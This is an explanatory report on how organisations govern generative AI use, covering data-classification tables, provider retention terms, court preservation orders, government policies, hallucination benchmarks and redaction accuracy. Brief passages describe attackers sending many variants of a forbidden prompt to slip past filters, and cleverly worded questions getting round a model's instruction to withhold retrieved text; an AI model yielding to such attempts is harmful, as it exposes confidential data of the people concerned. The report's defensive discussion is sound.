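# Data rules and human review in organisations' use of generative AI

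## What data rules and human review are meant to prevent

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The company that builds such a model and offers it to others is its provider. An organisation that uses the model in its own work or services is a deployer, such as a hospital that drafts discharge letters with Claude or a bank whose customers chat with an assistant built on Gemini. A company can be both, as Google is when its own staff use Gemini.

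Organisations that use generative AI commonly rely on two safeguards. Data rules set out what information staff may put into which AI tool. Human review, often called a "human in the loop", means that a person checks, corrects or approves the tool's output. Offices had similar safeguards long before chatbots, such as rules about confidential files and second signatures on letters.

The number of organisations that need such safeguards is growing fast. Among US companies with 250 or more employees, the share using AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August, when 22% of US businesses of all sizes used it. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT FutureTech study of what large companies disclose about AI risks, cites these figures from the US Census Bureau. They probably understate actual use, since a company can hardly report tools that its staff use without its knowledge.

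### The path of a request

Suppose a personnel officer has to write to an employee on long-term sick leave. She pastes the employee's file into a chat tool and asks for a letter stating how much sick pay remains.

Along with what she typed, the tool may send standing instructions, earlier messages from the same conversation, and documents it has fetched from the company's systems. All of this goes to servers run by the provider or by a cloud company hosting the model. There the model generates an answer one word or part of a word at a time. Depending on the type of account and its terms, the provider may keep a copy of the prompt and the answer, let some of its staff read them, or train later models on them. The answer appears on the officer's screen. She changes a line and sends the letter, and payroll acts on it.

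Information can leak at several points. When the officer presses Enter, the diagnosis in the file reaches another company. If that company stores a copy, the copy can leak later through a break-in or a careless employee. The answer can also reveal confidential information, for instance if the letter repeats a note about a colleague that was in the file. *Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations* (Joshi, Hassani and colleagues, 2025), a white paper led by the Vector Institute in Toronto, lists outputs that contain private or identifiable information among the main privacy concerns.

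Errors, by contrast, cause harm only when someone relies on them. The model may get the sum wrong, or the file may have been out of date before the officer pasted it. Either way, the harm comes when the employee receives the letter and plans three months of rent around money that will not arrive.

The two safeguards therefore act at different times. A data rule has to work before the prompt is sent, because the officer has no reliable way to withdraw a diagnosis once it is on someone else's servers. Review applies to the answer and protects most when it happens before anyone uses that answer, though some organisations check only selected outputs or check after the fact. The sum in the letter could still have been wrong even if the officer had first removed the name and the diagnosis, and a colleague who corrected the sum would still have left the diagnosis with the provider.

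The two safeguards overlap somewhat. A reviewer may notice the stray note about a colleague before the letter goes out, which prevents a leak to the letter's recipient but not any earlier leak. Data rules can also affect accuracy, sometimes for the worse. An officer who removes the start date of the sick leave, for example, removes something the model needs to calculate the sum. But a deployer that has only one of the safeguards leaves one of the two problems mostly unaddressed.

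Shadow AI, the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval, bypasses both data rules and human review. If the employer does not know about a tool, it has not decided what may go into it and has probably not arranged for anyone to check what comes out. Joshi and colleagues connect shadow AI with data leaks and the use of unreliable outputs. Their paper is based on a literature review and discussions with industry experts, so it does not measure how often either happens.

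### Invented facts

Deployers worry most about hallucination, in which a model produces a plausible but false statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong but plausible for a computer science dissertation.

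These hallucinations contradict the outside world, but others contradict the material in the prompt. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a model given the right document will produce an answer that agrees with it.

Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Spelling has patterns, and models rarely misspell. Birthdays have none, so a model that has not picked up a particular birthday has nothing to infer it from. The paper turns this into a bound by comparing two tasks: producing a valid statement, and sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Roughly,

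error rate in producing statements ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting them,

less two correction terms that are small in cases like birthdays, where each right date has 364 wrong ones beside it. It follows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contained no mistakes at all. Much of what an organisation asks about is of this sort: a clause in one supplier's contract, a seldom-used regulation. Its internal rules may not be in the training text even once.

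The bound applies to models that have only been pretrained. Providers then train them further, partly to reduce hallucination, but the second half of the argument is that guessing survives this training because of how tests are scored. Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and providers compete on these scores.

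*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews several other explanations for hallucination, including a mathematical proof that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs, and evidence that human raters, whose judgements guide later training, prefer answers that agree with them. The proof does not show how often errors occur in any one company's work. The paper also cites evidence that models have usable signals of their own uncertainty, which suggests that training can make guessing much rarer. Recent test results support this for some models but not others.

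### What a rate of 4% or 59% measures

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as business, health, law and software. Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, explains that the instructions tell a model to answer only if it is confident, and that a wrong answer is worse than none. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

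In the autumn of 2026, the "hallucination rate" on this test ranged from 4% to 59% across leading models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published three weeks later.

It is easy to misread these as the share of answers that are wrong. The formula, which the firm gives on its results page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is

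hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The rate measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly. Of every 100 questions that GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59 and a partial answer or none to the other 41. The rate excludes correct answers, so it does not show how often a model fails to answer correctly.

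The difference is large enough to reverse a ranking. Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) and a net score (accuracy minus the share answered wrongly). The total number of wrong answers each model gave can be calculated from these, and the table marks figures calculated this way with "about".

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
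|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | 48% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | about 57% | 79% | about 12% |

When it cannot answer a question, Claude Fable 5.2 guesses more often than Claude Opus 5.5, but it gives fewer wrong answers overall because there are fewer questions it cannot answer. It also has the best net score of any model on the test. Gemini 4 Argon gives very few wrong answers, but it gives no full answer to about half the questions.

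The better model for a deployer depends a good deal on who reads the output. Excluding partial answers, about one in 25 of Argon's answers was wrong, compared with about one in eight of Fable 5.2's. Staff who can check each answer against a source may do better with the model that answers more. The model that declines more often seems safer where nobody checks, or where people tend to accept whatever the machine suggests (automation bias).

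A deployer could not learn its own error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong in a way that matters for the task, even from the full set of figures. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions hard enough that only an expert in the field could answer them. The questions also test recall, whereas the personnel officer gave the model a file to work from. Results differ by field too. Among the models of 2025, the leaders in the test's six domains came from three different companies, and the paper advises choosing a model by use case. The test also has its own standard for what counts as a mistake. The correct answer to one question, on the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, is 24.8, and "25" counts as partially correct. That rounding might be fine in a briefing note but unacceptable in an engineering specification.

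Many serious errors, such as leaving out key facts, do not involve inventing anything. On one of the firm's coding tests, GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family as Astra, scored 14 points below its predecessor because it was more likely to omit such facts. A hallucination rate would not count these omissions, and a reviewer who checks only the sentences on the page could also miss them.

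The figures also go out of date quickly. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, on an older version of the test. On the current version, GPT-6 Astra scored 50% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 59%. A deployer that chose a model for its low rate would have to recheck the rate at every update. Published rates help somewhat in shortlisting models, but a deployer has to measure errors on its own work to decide how much review a task needs.

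### What large companies disclose

Most large companies say nothing in public about errors and leaks from AI, even though AI use is common and these problems are well known. Saeri and colleagues studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025, plus 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. Of these 200 companies, 186 were deployers. The researchers collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and looked for statements that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. A language model sorted the passages, and human reviewers made the final decision on each company and risk.

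Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the 1,000 largest is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%. It is higher because about 65 of the 100 companies drawn at random from the other 900 acknowledged no AI risk, and each of those 100 represents nine companies in the estimate.

Only a minority of the top 100 acknowledged the risks closest to the two safeguards. Loss of privacy, which includes leaks of confidential information, was acknowledged by 26%, and false information by 16%. Only 6% acknowledged overreliance and unsafe use, the category closest to a reviewer approving a wrong answer.

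The study measured public acknowledgement, so it does not show that 62% of large companies have no safeguards. A company may manage a risk without advertising it, perhaps to keep an advantage over competitors. The search left out internal policies for employees unless the company had published them, and one would expect a rule about pasting personnel files into a chatbot to be in those policies. The search may also have missed some documents. The researchers invited companies to correct any errors, but only 16 replied.

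The study found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some measure against AI risks, while only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three described a measure without naming a risk it addressed. A company can also acknowledge a risk and do nothing about it. The companies rarely gave enough detail for the researchers to match a measure to a risk, and the figure of 71 does not show how many companies have data rules or reviews that work.

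## Deciding which data may go into which AI tool

A data rule helps only if staff can tell, before they enter a document into an AI tool, whether it is allowed there. The simplest form is a table with kinds of data down the side, tools across the top, and a yes, a no or a condition in each cell. To build one, an organisation lists its data, classifies it, lists its tools and types of account, reads the provider's terms for each, and then fills in the cells.

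Suppose an English council's housing office lists the data its staff handle. The list might include press releases, tenants' letters, a repairs contract, the source code of a booking system, and medical notes from tenants who need a ground-floor flat. A real list would be longer, but it should likewise name documents that staff recognise, especially those they would be tempted to paste into a chatbot.

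### Classifying the data

Data classification means sorting information into levels by the harm its disclosure would cause. An organisation that already classifies its files and emails does better to use the same levels for AI than to create a second set. The Australian government calls routine information OFFICIAL, with OFFICIAL: Sensitive and PROTECTED above it. The State of Oregon allows only Level 1 ("Published") and Level 2 ("Limited") data in Microsoft Copilot and similar tools. To apply this rule, staff need to know only which level a document has.

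Levels alone are not enough to decide which data may go into a tool. A list of tenants' phone numbers may be routine information for the office, but privacy law still applies to it. A supplier's manual may be harmless to disclose but belong to someone else. Source code that looks routine may contain a password. The table therefore needs separate rows for personal data, and probably for code and other people's material.

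### Listing the tools

The list needs a line for each combination of product, account and seller, and sometimes for each model, because a brand name alone doesn't identify a tool. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly*, warns government staff that public and business tools can look alike. For example, Microsoft 365 Copilot is a business product, while Microsoft Copilot is a public one for individuals. When an organisation buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, Amazon processes the data under its own terms, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

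Socitm, a British association for people who run technology in local government, publishes a policy template that would suit the housing office. It distinguishes between public chatbots, AI features in office software, tools the council built, tools it bought, and open models it runs itself. Any tool missing from the list is unauthorised, including the chatbot that launched last week. To add a tool, staff must name it and state the purpose, the type and classification of the data, the expected output, and how they will use that output.

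### Reading the provider's terms

A tool's place in the table depends on six terms: whether the provider trains models on what users enter, how long it keeps the text, which of its staff can read it, where it stores and processes it, which subcontractors receive it, and whether deletion really removes it. These terms can differ widely between a provider's consumer and business accounts. The terms below come from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (consumer) and *How long do you store my organization's data?* (business), and OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), which gives retention periods for each plan. An API is the connection an organisation's own software uses to call a model.

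| Account | Training on what users enter | Usual storage | Longer storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, personal | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | If the user allows it | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years for training data, 2 years for chats flagged as misuse |
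| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Depends on the user's setting | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Where law or security requires it |
| Claude for Work, Claude Enterprise | Only with express permission | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for flagged chats |
| Claude API | Only with express permission | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for flagged content |
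| ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu | Not by default | As long as the administrator chooses, then up to 30 days | Where law requires it |
| OpenAI API | Not by default | 30 days in logs | Where law requires it |

Training on an organisation's data is hard to undo. A Claude user who deletes a chat keeps it out of future training, but the text stays in models that Anthropic has already trained and in training runs under way. On a personal account, the employee chooses whether the provider may train on her employer's documents. *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists which accounts OpenAI excludes from training by default. API customers can opt in, so an administrator should check that nobody in the organisation has done so.

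*Retention.* The longer a provider keeps text, the more time there is for a leak or a court order. Giving feedback can extend this period without the user noticing. Anthropic keeps data attached to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for five years, including on business accounts. On a personal Gemini account with Keep Activity off, feedback can include the last 24 hours of chats, and Google keeps what its reviewers see for up to three years. If an officer reports a bad answer about a tenant, Google may therefore keep the chat for up to three years instead of 72 hours.

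Google has human reviewers, including contractors, read some Gemini chats from personal accounts, and it asks users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Turning off the Keep Activity setting stops reviews meant to improve the service, but not reviews for safety. Work accounts can have different terms, and the organisation's administrator controls their activity settings.

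*Location.* An AI provider may store data in one country and process it in another. OpenAI offers eligible business customers storage in ten places, including the UK, Australia and India, but only in the US and Europe does it offer to keep the computing that generates answers within the region. An Australian agency that stores its data in Australia may therefore still be sending its prompts abroad for processing.

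*Subcontractors.* Microsoft 365 Copilot can use models from Anthropic, which acts as Microsoft's subcontractor. According to Jersey Finance's *Anthropic Comes to Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft switches these models off by default for customers in the EU and the UK because the processing takes place outside the EU Data Boundary, the area within which Microsoft undertakes to keep European customers' data. An administrator who switches them on changes where the data is processed, though schneider.im, a blog on Microsoft products, notes that no customer data is stored outside the EU. The office would then need to recheck Copilot's cell in the table, even though the tool's name has stayed the same.

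*Deletion.* Each provider's promise to delete has exceptions, and they apply even to the accounts with the strictest terms.

### What "zero retention" leaves out

Under zero data retention, a provider keeps neither the prompt nor the answer after it has sent the answer. This usually covers less than a buyer would assume. Anthropic offers it for the API and, separately, for its coding tool, but not for ordinary chat in its Team and Enterprise plans. A council could therefore have a zero-retention contract that covers its booking system while most of its staff use a chat product that the contract doesn't cover.

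Some API features also require the provider to store data. Anthropic keeps batches of requests for 29 days, and uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. Its software does not block zero-retention customers from using these features, so a programmer can send data outside the zero-retention arrangement with one line of code. Even under that arrangement, Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as misuse.

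Data retention can also depend on the model. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it did so because some attacks only show up across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when automated systems raise a flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

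*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that customers objected to the retention requirement and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. The title overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30-day retention as the default for every model in the group up to Fable 5.2, released in November. Eligible customers can have zero retention for their own internal applications until Anthropic finishes a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's cloud.

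In August, OpenAI instead promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep zero data retention available for its most advanced models. Automated systems would look for patterns across requests and show OpenAI only the type of risk they had found. OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report them.

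All this happened within six months. Whoever keeps the table should date each cell and recheck the terms whenever staff get a new model, because the retention period can change even when the account stays the same.

### When a court orders a provider to keep data

In the spring of 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright infringement lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other publishers. OpenAI had been promising to remove deleted chats and API content within 30 days. According to the law firm Duane Morris, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, the court reasoned that once a lawsuit has begun, even data that would normally be deleted can be important evidence. OpenAI's terms allowed it to comply, because they promise deletion "unless we are legally required to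 retain" the data.

The order's effect depended on the type of account. According to OpenAI, it covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero retention, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. API customers with zero retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no data of theirs to preserve. ChatGPT Team was a paid plan for businesses, so a council that had bought it instead of relying on free accounts would still have had its deleted chats kept for months.

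OpenAI's general duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The logs already saved stay in storage, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI must still save logs from accounts linked to dozens of website domains that the publishers named, wherever the requests come from.

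Courts can order AI providers to disclose data as well as store it. In March 2026 the same judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected text, and may not be the ones saved under the 2025 order. "Deleted within 30 days" in the table therefore means "usually deleted within 30 days". If an organisation could not accept a document surfacing in somebody else's lawsuit, it should keep that document away from any provider that stores it.

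### The Australian Department of Finance's rules

Australia's Department of Finance has one of the clearest published examples of a classification-to-tool rule. It released two versions of its staff guidance, dated March and April 2026, after a freedom of information request. As IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* summarises it, the classification of the data decides which tool staff may use, and the task does not. In table form the rules come to this:

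| Information | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini; Copilot Chat; full Copilot in web mode | Full Copilot in work mode |
|---|---|---|
| Unofficial, or OFFICIAL and not sensitive | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive or protected | No | With a registered use case |
| Personal | No | After a privacy assessment and consultation with the Privacy Team |

An official can use ChatGPT to summarise a public report. To summarise a protected briefing, she needs Copilot in work mode, which runs inside the department's own computing environment. Such a rule lets her choose the tool by the document's marking, without having to judge how risky summarising is.

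Finance gives Copilot Chat the same limits as a public chatbot, even though, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, prompts stay within the Microsoft 365 service and do not train the underlying models. The department seems to put more weight on whether a tool runs inside its own environment than on what the provider promises. Staff can also easily break the limits by accident. The department's earlier *Guidance on the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)* describes a switch in the browser between "Work" and "Web", so one click can change which documents are allowed.

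Whether an official may put data into a tool also depends on the task. Any use of sensitive or protected information must appear in the department's register of AI uses, so an official may put a protected briefing into work mode only for a registered purpose. Managers must make clear which tasks staff may not do with AI, and the department limits itself to low-risk uses.

Personal information has its own procedure. Staff must complete a Privacy Impact Threshold Assessment, a short check on whether a fuller privacy assessment is needed, and consult the Privacy Team. They must also confirm that the people concerned have received a notice that Finance may use AI on their information. This could rule out many older files, because people gave their details before such notices existed. According to IDM, the March version sent staff with personal information to the general register, while the April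 version sent them to the Privacy Team. The department's general instructions still tell staff to register any use of personal information that has no prior approval, so a careful official would register the use and consult the Privacy Team.

Some conditions apply whatever the data. Staff must first take a training course. They also need consultation or approval before buying a paid tool, according to Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance*. They must disclose their use of AI when it significantly influences a decision or when no subject expert has checked the content, and people make the final decisions.

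### Default access and case-by-case approval

Finance wrote its rules after a change in national policy. In October 2025 the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) replaced its interim guidance with advice meant to get more agencies to give their staff access to public tools. *Managing access to public generative AI tools* recommends that agencies start by allowing the tools for information up to OFFICIAL, though each agency still decides for itself. Staff may not enter anything marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above, personal information, or other people's copyright material. The law firm Mallesons, in *Not sensitive?*, interprets the new advice as a move from caution to controlled access.

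The Australian government also handles part of the contract review centrally. Under the Department of Home Affairs' *OFFICIAL Information Use with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, agencies may give staff AI products from OpenAI, Anthropic or a certified host such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon without a further check on foreign ownership. Products from any other provider need that check first. This spares small agencies a difficult check, but they are still responsible for reviewing retention and the other terms.

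The agency lets staff enter OFFICIAL information but also tells them to assume that anything they enter could become public. These instructions are hard to reconcile, because plenty of OFFICIAL information, such as a half-finished draft, is unpublished for a reason. An employee who took the warning literally would roughly be following the Scottish Government's rule, which is to share nothing one would not tell a member of the public (Villegas, 2025, *Scottish civil servants told not to discuss policy with ChatGPT*).

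Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs benefits and state pensions, relies on approval instead of a fixed table. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, updated in April 2026, lets staff with a business need use the department's approved tools and any online tool they can reach from their work devices. But they need a governance board's explicit approval before they enter data marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above, personal data, or non-public code. They also need approval for significant changes, such as adding personal data to a use that had none. Processing personal data also requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned. Suppliers need the department's approval for the same three kinds of data.

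A Finance official with a protected document knows at once which tool to use, while a British official with a benefit claim has to ask the board, and the policy sets no deadline for an answer. But the board can consider the particular tool and purpose, which suits uses that nobody foresaw. For an organisation with many staff doing similar work, a table with an approval route for exceptions seems better, since a board that had to rule on every tenant's letter would soon delay the work.

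### Banning the tools or controlling access

A ban on public AI tools is attractive because it can be stated in one sentence and does not require staff to distinguish between products with the same name, such as Copilot. It also does not depend on staff classifying documents correctly or noticing when a provider changes its retention terms. A more permissive rule leaves room for mistakes that may be impossible to undo.

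The main objection to bans is that people use the tools anyway. *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (Hart, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) found unauthorised or prohibited use in Australian government policy work, and the Digital Transformation Agency asserts, without giving figures, that restrictive policies drive "significant shadow usage". Evidence of forbidden use doesn't show how much of it a looser rule would prevent, and a looser rule may also lead some staff to paste text into a chatbot for the first time. There is still good reason to worry about bans, because an employee who gets round one will probably use a personal account, which has the weakest protection. Under the terms above, the provider may train on the text or have contractors read it.

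Controlled access can also fail if staff cannot use the approved tool with their own data. An official at Australia's Attorney-General's Department recalled that staff typically reacted to such tools by saying, "I've got actual work to do, and I can't use my data." The department now backs Copilot Chat and Google's NotebookLM in controlled spaces, according to iTnews' *Attorney-General's Dept backs Copilot Chat, Google NotebookLM*. The Australian government is also providing its own assistant, GovAI Chat, which the Department of Finance says processes data within the country.

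An organisation that can supply a business tool should generally prefer controlled access to a general ban, and should make sure that staff can use at least one approved tool with their everyday work documents. It can still ban particular tools. The Department for Work and Pensions forbids staff from trying to access the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on work devices, but lets them request access to other blocked AI sites. A small organisation that has no business account and little use for one loses less from a general ban, though it should still tell staff how to request an exception.

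### The housing office's table

The housing office has three tools to place: a public chatbot, a business chat account whose provider does not train on its data, and an assistant that runs inside the council's own systems. It could fill in the table like this:

| Document | Public chatbot | Business chat account | Assistant inside the council's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | Yes, once published | Yes | Yes |
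| Repairs contract | No | If its confidentiality clause allows | If its confidentiality clause allows |
| Source code | No | With approval | With approval |
| Tenant's letter | No | No | For an approved use, after an impact assessment |
| Medical note | No | No | No, unless the data protection officer approves that exact use |

The press release is the easy case, except that before publication it may contain news under embargo or the name of a tenant who has not yet agreed to appear in it. Such a draft should go only into a business tool, if any, and the tenant's name should be removed first.

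The contract contains the supplier's prices, and it probably has a clause against disclosing them to third parties. An AI provider is a third party even with zero retention, so the clause may still apply. The contract manager has to read the clause, and can ask for a change when the contract comes up for renewal.

Source code can show an attacker how the booking system works, and programmers sometimes leave passwords in it. These risks are reason enough to copy the British department's approval rule. The approval should name the features programmers may use, since some features store files. Code the council has already published can go into any AI tool where published press releases are allowed.

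The tenant's letter includes a name and address, and often details of debts, neighbours or children. Socitm's template forbids entering personal information without authorisation and a completed impact assessment. Keeping such letters out of the business chat account follows the Australian Finance Department's stricter policy. An office could reasonably allow the letters in that account after the same assessment if its contract limits data retention and keeps storage and processing in the UK. It probably should allow them if its staff spend most of their time answering letters.

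The table's strictest row is for the medical note because disclosure could do the tenant lasting harm, and data protection law gives health information extra protection. Even the internal assistant is risky, because Microsoft says Copilot follows an organisation's existing permissions. If the note is saved in a folder that the whole office can open, it could appear in Copilot's answer to a colleague. The officer rarely needs to enter the note. She can ask any of the three tools for a standard letter offering a ground-floor flat, then add the tenant's name to the letter herself.

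## Enforcing the data rules and responding to leaks

The housing office's table sets out where each document may go, but a hurried officer can still paste a tenant's letter into a public chatbot. Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has changed what it expects of organisations after repeated cases of this kind. Its *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a series of breach reports from public bodies and companies whose staff had put personal data into public AI tools against internal guidelines. Some had used tools their employer did not allow, and others had used an allowed tool for data that the guidelines did not permit in it.

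Most of these organisations had written guidelines and had tried to make staff aware of them, but Datatilsynet concluded that this is often not enough. When an organisation handles a lot of personal data, the authority will now also look for technical measures and for checks that they work, such as logging staff's use of AI and inspecting samples. Breach reports can't be used to measure how often guidelines succeed, because organisations don't report the leaks that guidelines prevent, but they are good evidence that written rules and training won't prevent every leak.

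### Sending less

The easiest control is to leave information out of the prompt. An officer who wants a polite refusal letter can describe the situation in a sentence instead of attaching the tenant's file. The office can also build this control into a tool, such as a form that sends only the type of flat, the floor and the date of the offer.

People often send more than they realise. An uploaded text document may include comments and earlier wording, and an uploaded spreadsheet may include hidden columns. Copying only the relevant paragraph into the chat avoids this. A form stops limiting what officers send when they start typing whole case histories into the "other remarks" box.

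Long prompts, frequent attachments and answers that mention things the task did not need are signs that users are sharing too much data. When users leave out too much, they get back a request for a missing date or, worse, an answer with a made-up one.

### Redaction

Redaction software searches a text for names, addresses, account numbers and similar details, and removes or replaces them before the text reaches the model. Replacement usually works better, because a model can still follow a letter in which "Mrs Okafor" has become "Tenant A" throughout. A program on the office's systems keeps the list of replacements and puts the real name back into the answer. The redaction software should also run on those systems, or under a contract that covers the unredacted text, because a redaction service in someone else's cloud receives the full letter.

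In 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free redaction model that organisations can run on their own machines. OpenAI reported that the model found 98% of the personal details in a standard test set, and that 94% of what it marked was personal. The test texts were artificial, so the model may well find it harder to redact a scanned letter full of spelling mistakes.

Even 98% leaves a lot behind. Suppose the office redacts 1,000 documents with ten identifiers each. The software finds 9,800 of the 10,000 identifiers and misses 200. If each miss is independent of the others, a document comes out clean with probability

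0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817,

so about 183 of the 1,000 documents still contain at least one identifier. The same calculation for other detection rates gives:

| Identifiers found | Identifiers missed | Documents with at least one left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | about 651 |
| 95% | 500 | about 401 |
| 98% | 200 | about 183 |
| 99% | 100 | about 96 |
| 99.9% | 10 | about 10 |

Real misses are probably not independent. Software that fails to recognise an unusual surname will tend to miss it every time, so the misses are concentrated in fewer documents. At the extreme, all 200 misses could be in 20 documents, with every identifier in them left intact. Most tenants would then be better off, but a few would be much worse off, and they might well be the people with the least common names.

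Vendors often publish an F1 score instead of a detection rate. Kocaman, Santas and colleagues (2025), in *Can Zero-Shot Commercial APIs Deliver Regulatory-Grade Clinical Text DeIdentification?*, tested four tools on 48 clinical documents that medical experts had marked up. Software from John Snow Labs, the company where the researchers work, scored 96%. Microsoft's service scored 91%, Amazon's 83% and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o 79%. The score combines two things:

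F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R),

where R is the share of identifiers that the tool finds and P is the share of its markings that are correct. Only R matters for leaks. A tool with an F1 of 96% could have an R as low as 92%, if it never marked anything wrongly. At ten identifiers per document, that would leave about 550 of 1,000 documents with something in them. A buyer should therefore ask for R, measured on documents like its own.

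People also miss identifiers, which is a reason not to treat a manual check as perfect. Dutch councils are supposed to remove personal data from documents before publishing them, but *Dutch councils still publishing residents' personal data* (Quell, 2026) reports that an investigation by the broadcaster NOS and its programme Nieuwsuur found residents' citizen service numbers in 255 published documents. The regulator had told councils to take more care as early as 2017, according to *Dutch municipalities still leaking citizen data 9 years after order to tighten* (NL Times, 2026). These documents went onto public websites, not into AI tools, and the figure gives no error rate without a count of all published documents.

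Someone has to read a random sample of the redacted texts to see whether redaction is failing. If a careful reader checks 300 texts and finds no identifiers, the office can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the redacted texts still contain one.

### Why removing names may not be enough

A note about "a former firefighter in the sheltered flats who lost a leg in March" contains no name, address or number, so redaction software may leave it unchanged, even though many neighbours would know who the person is.

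Ordinary details can identify people just as well when combined. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Latanya Sweeney estimated that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of postcode, date of birth and sex. Matching such combinations used to require data organised in tables, but Lermen, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) that language models can do it with free text. One test was to match accounts on the discussion site Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles using what people had written. In the best result across all their tests, the models found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct, whereas older methods found almost none of the true matches.

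Those people had written a lot in public, and a single letter from a tenant gives a model less information. There is also no reason to think that AI providers try to identify the people in prompts, but someone else might after a leak. European data protection law also still treats a redacted text as personal data if someone could reasonably identify the person from it. A redacted medical note should therefore stay in the medical row of the table until someone who knows the case has judged that it no longer identifies anyone.

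### Limiting what a model can retrieve

Many workplace assistants search the organisation's files and add passages to the prompt automatically, so an officer may type nothing confidential and still get an answer based on a confidential document. Retrieval permissions are meant to prevent this. The system splits documents into passages and records who may open each one. When the officer asks a question, the system finds relevant passages, discards any that her account may not open, and gives the model the rest.

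The filter has to act before the text reaches the model. Some systems instead give the model everything and instruct it not to reveal certain parts. This approach is much weaker, because a cleverly worded question may get round the instruction.

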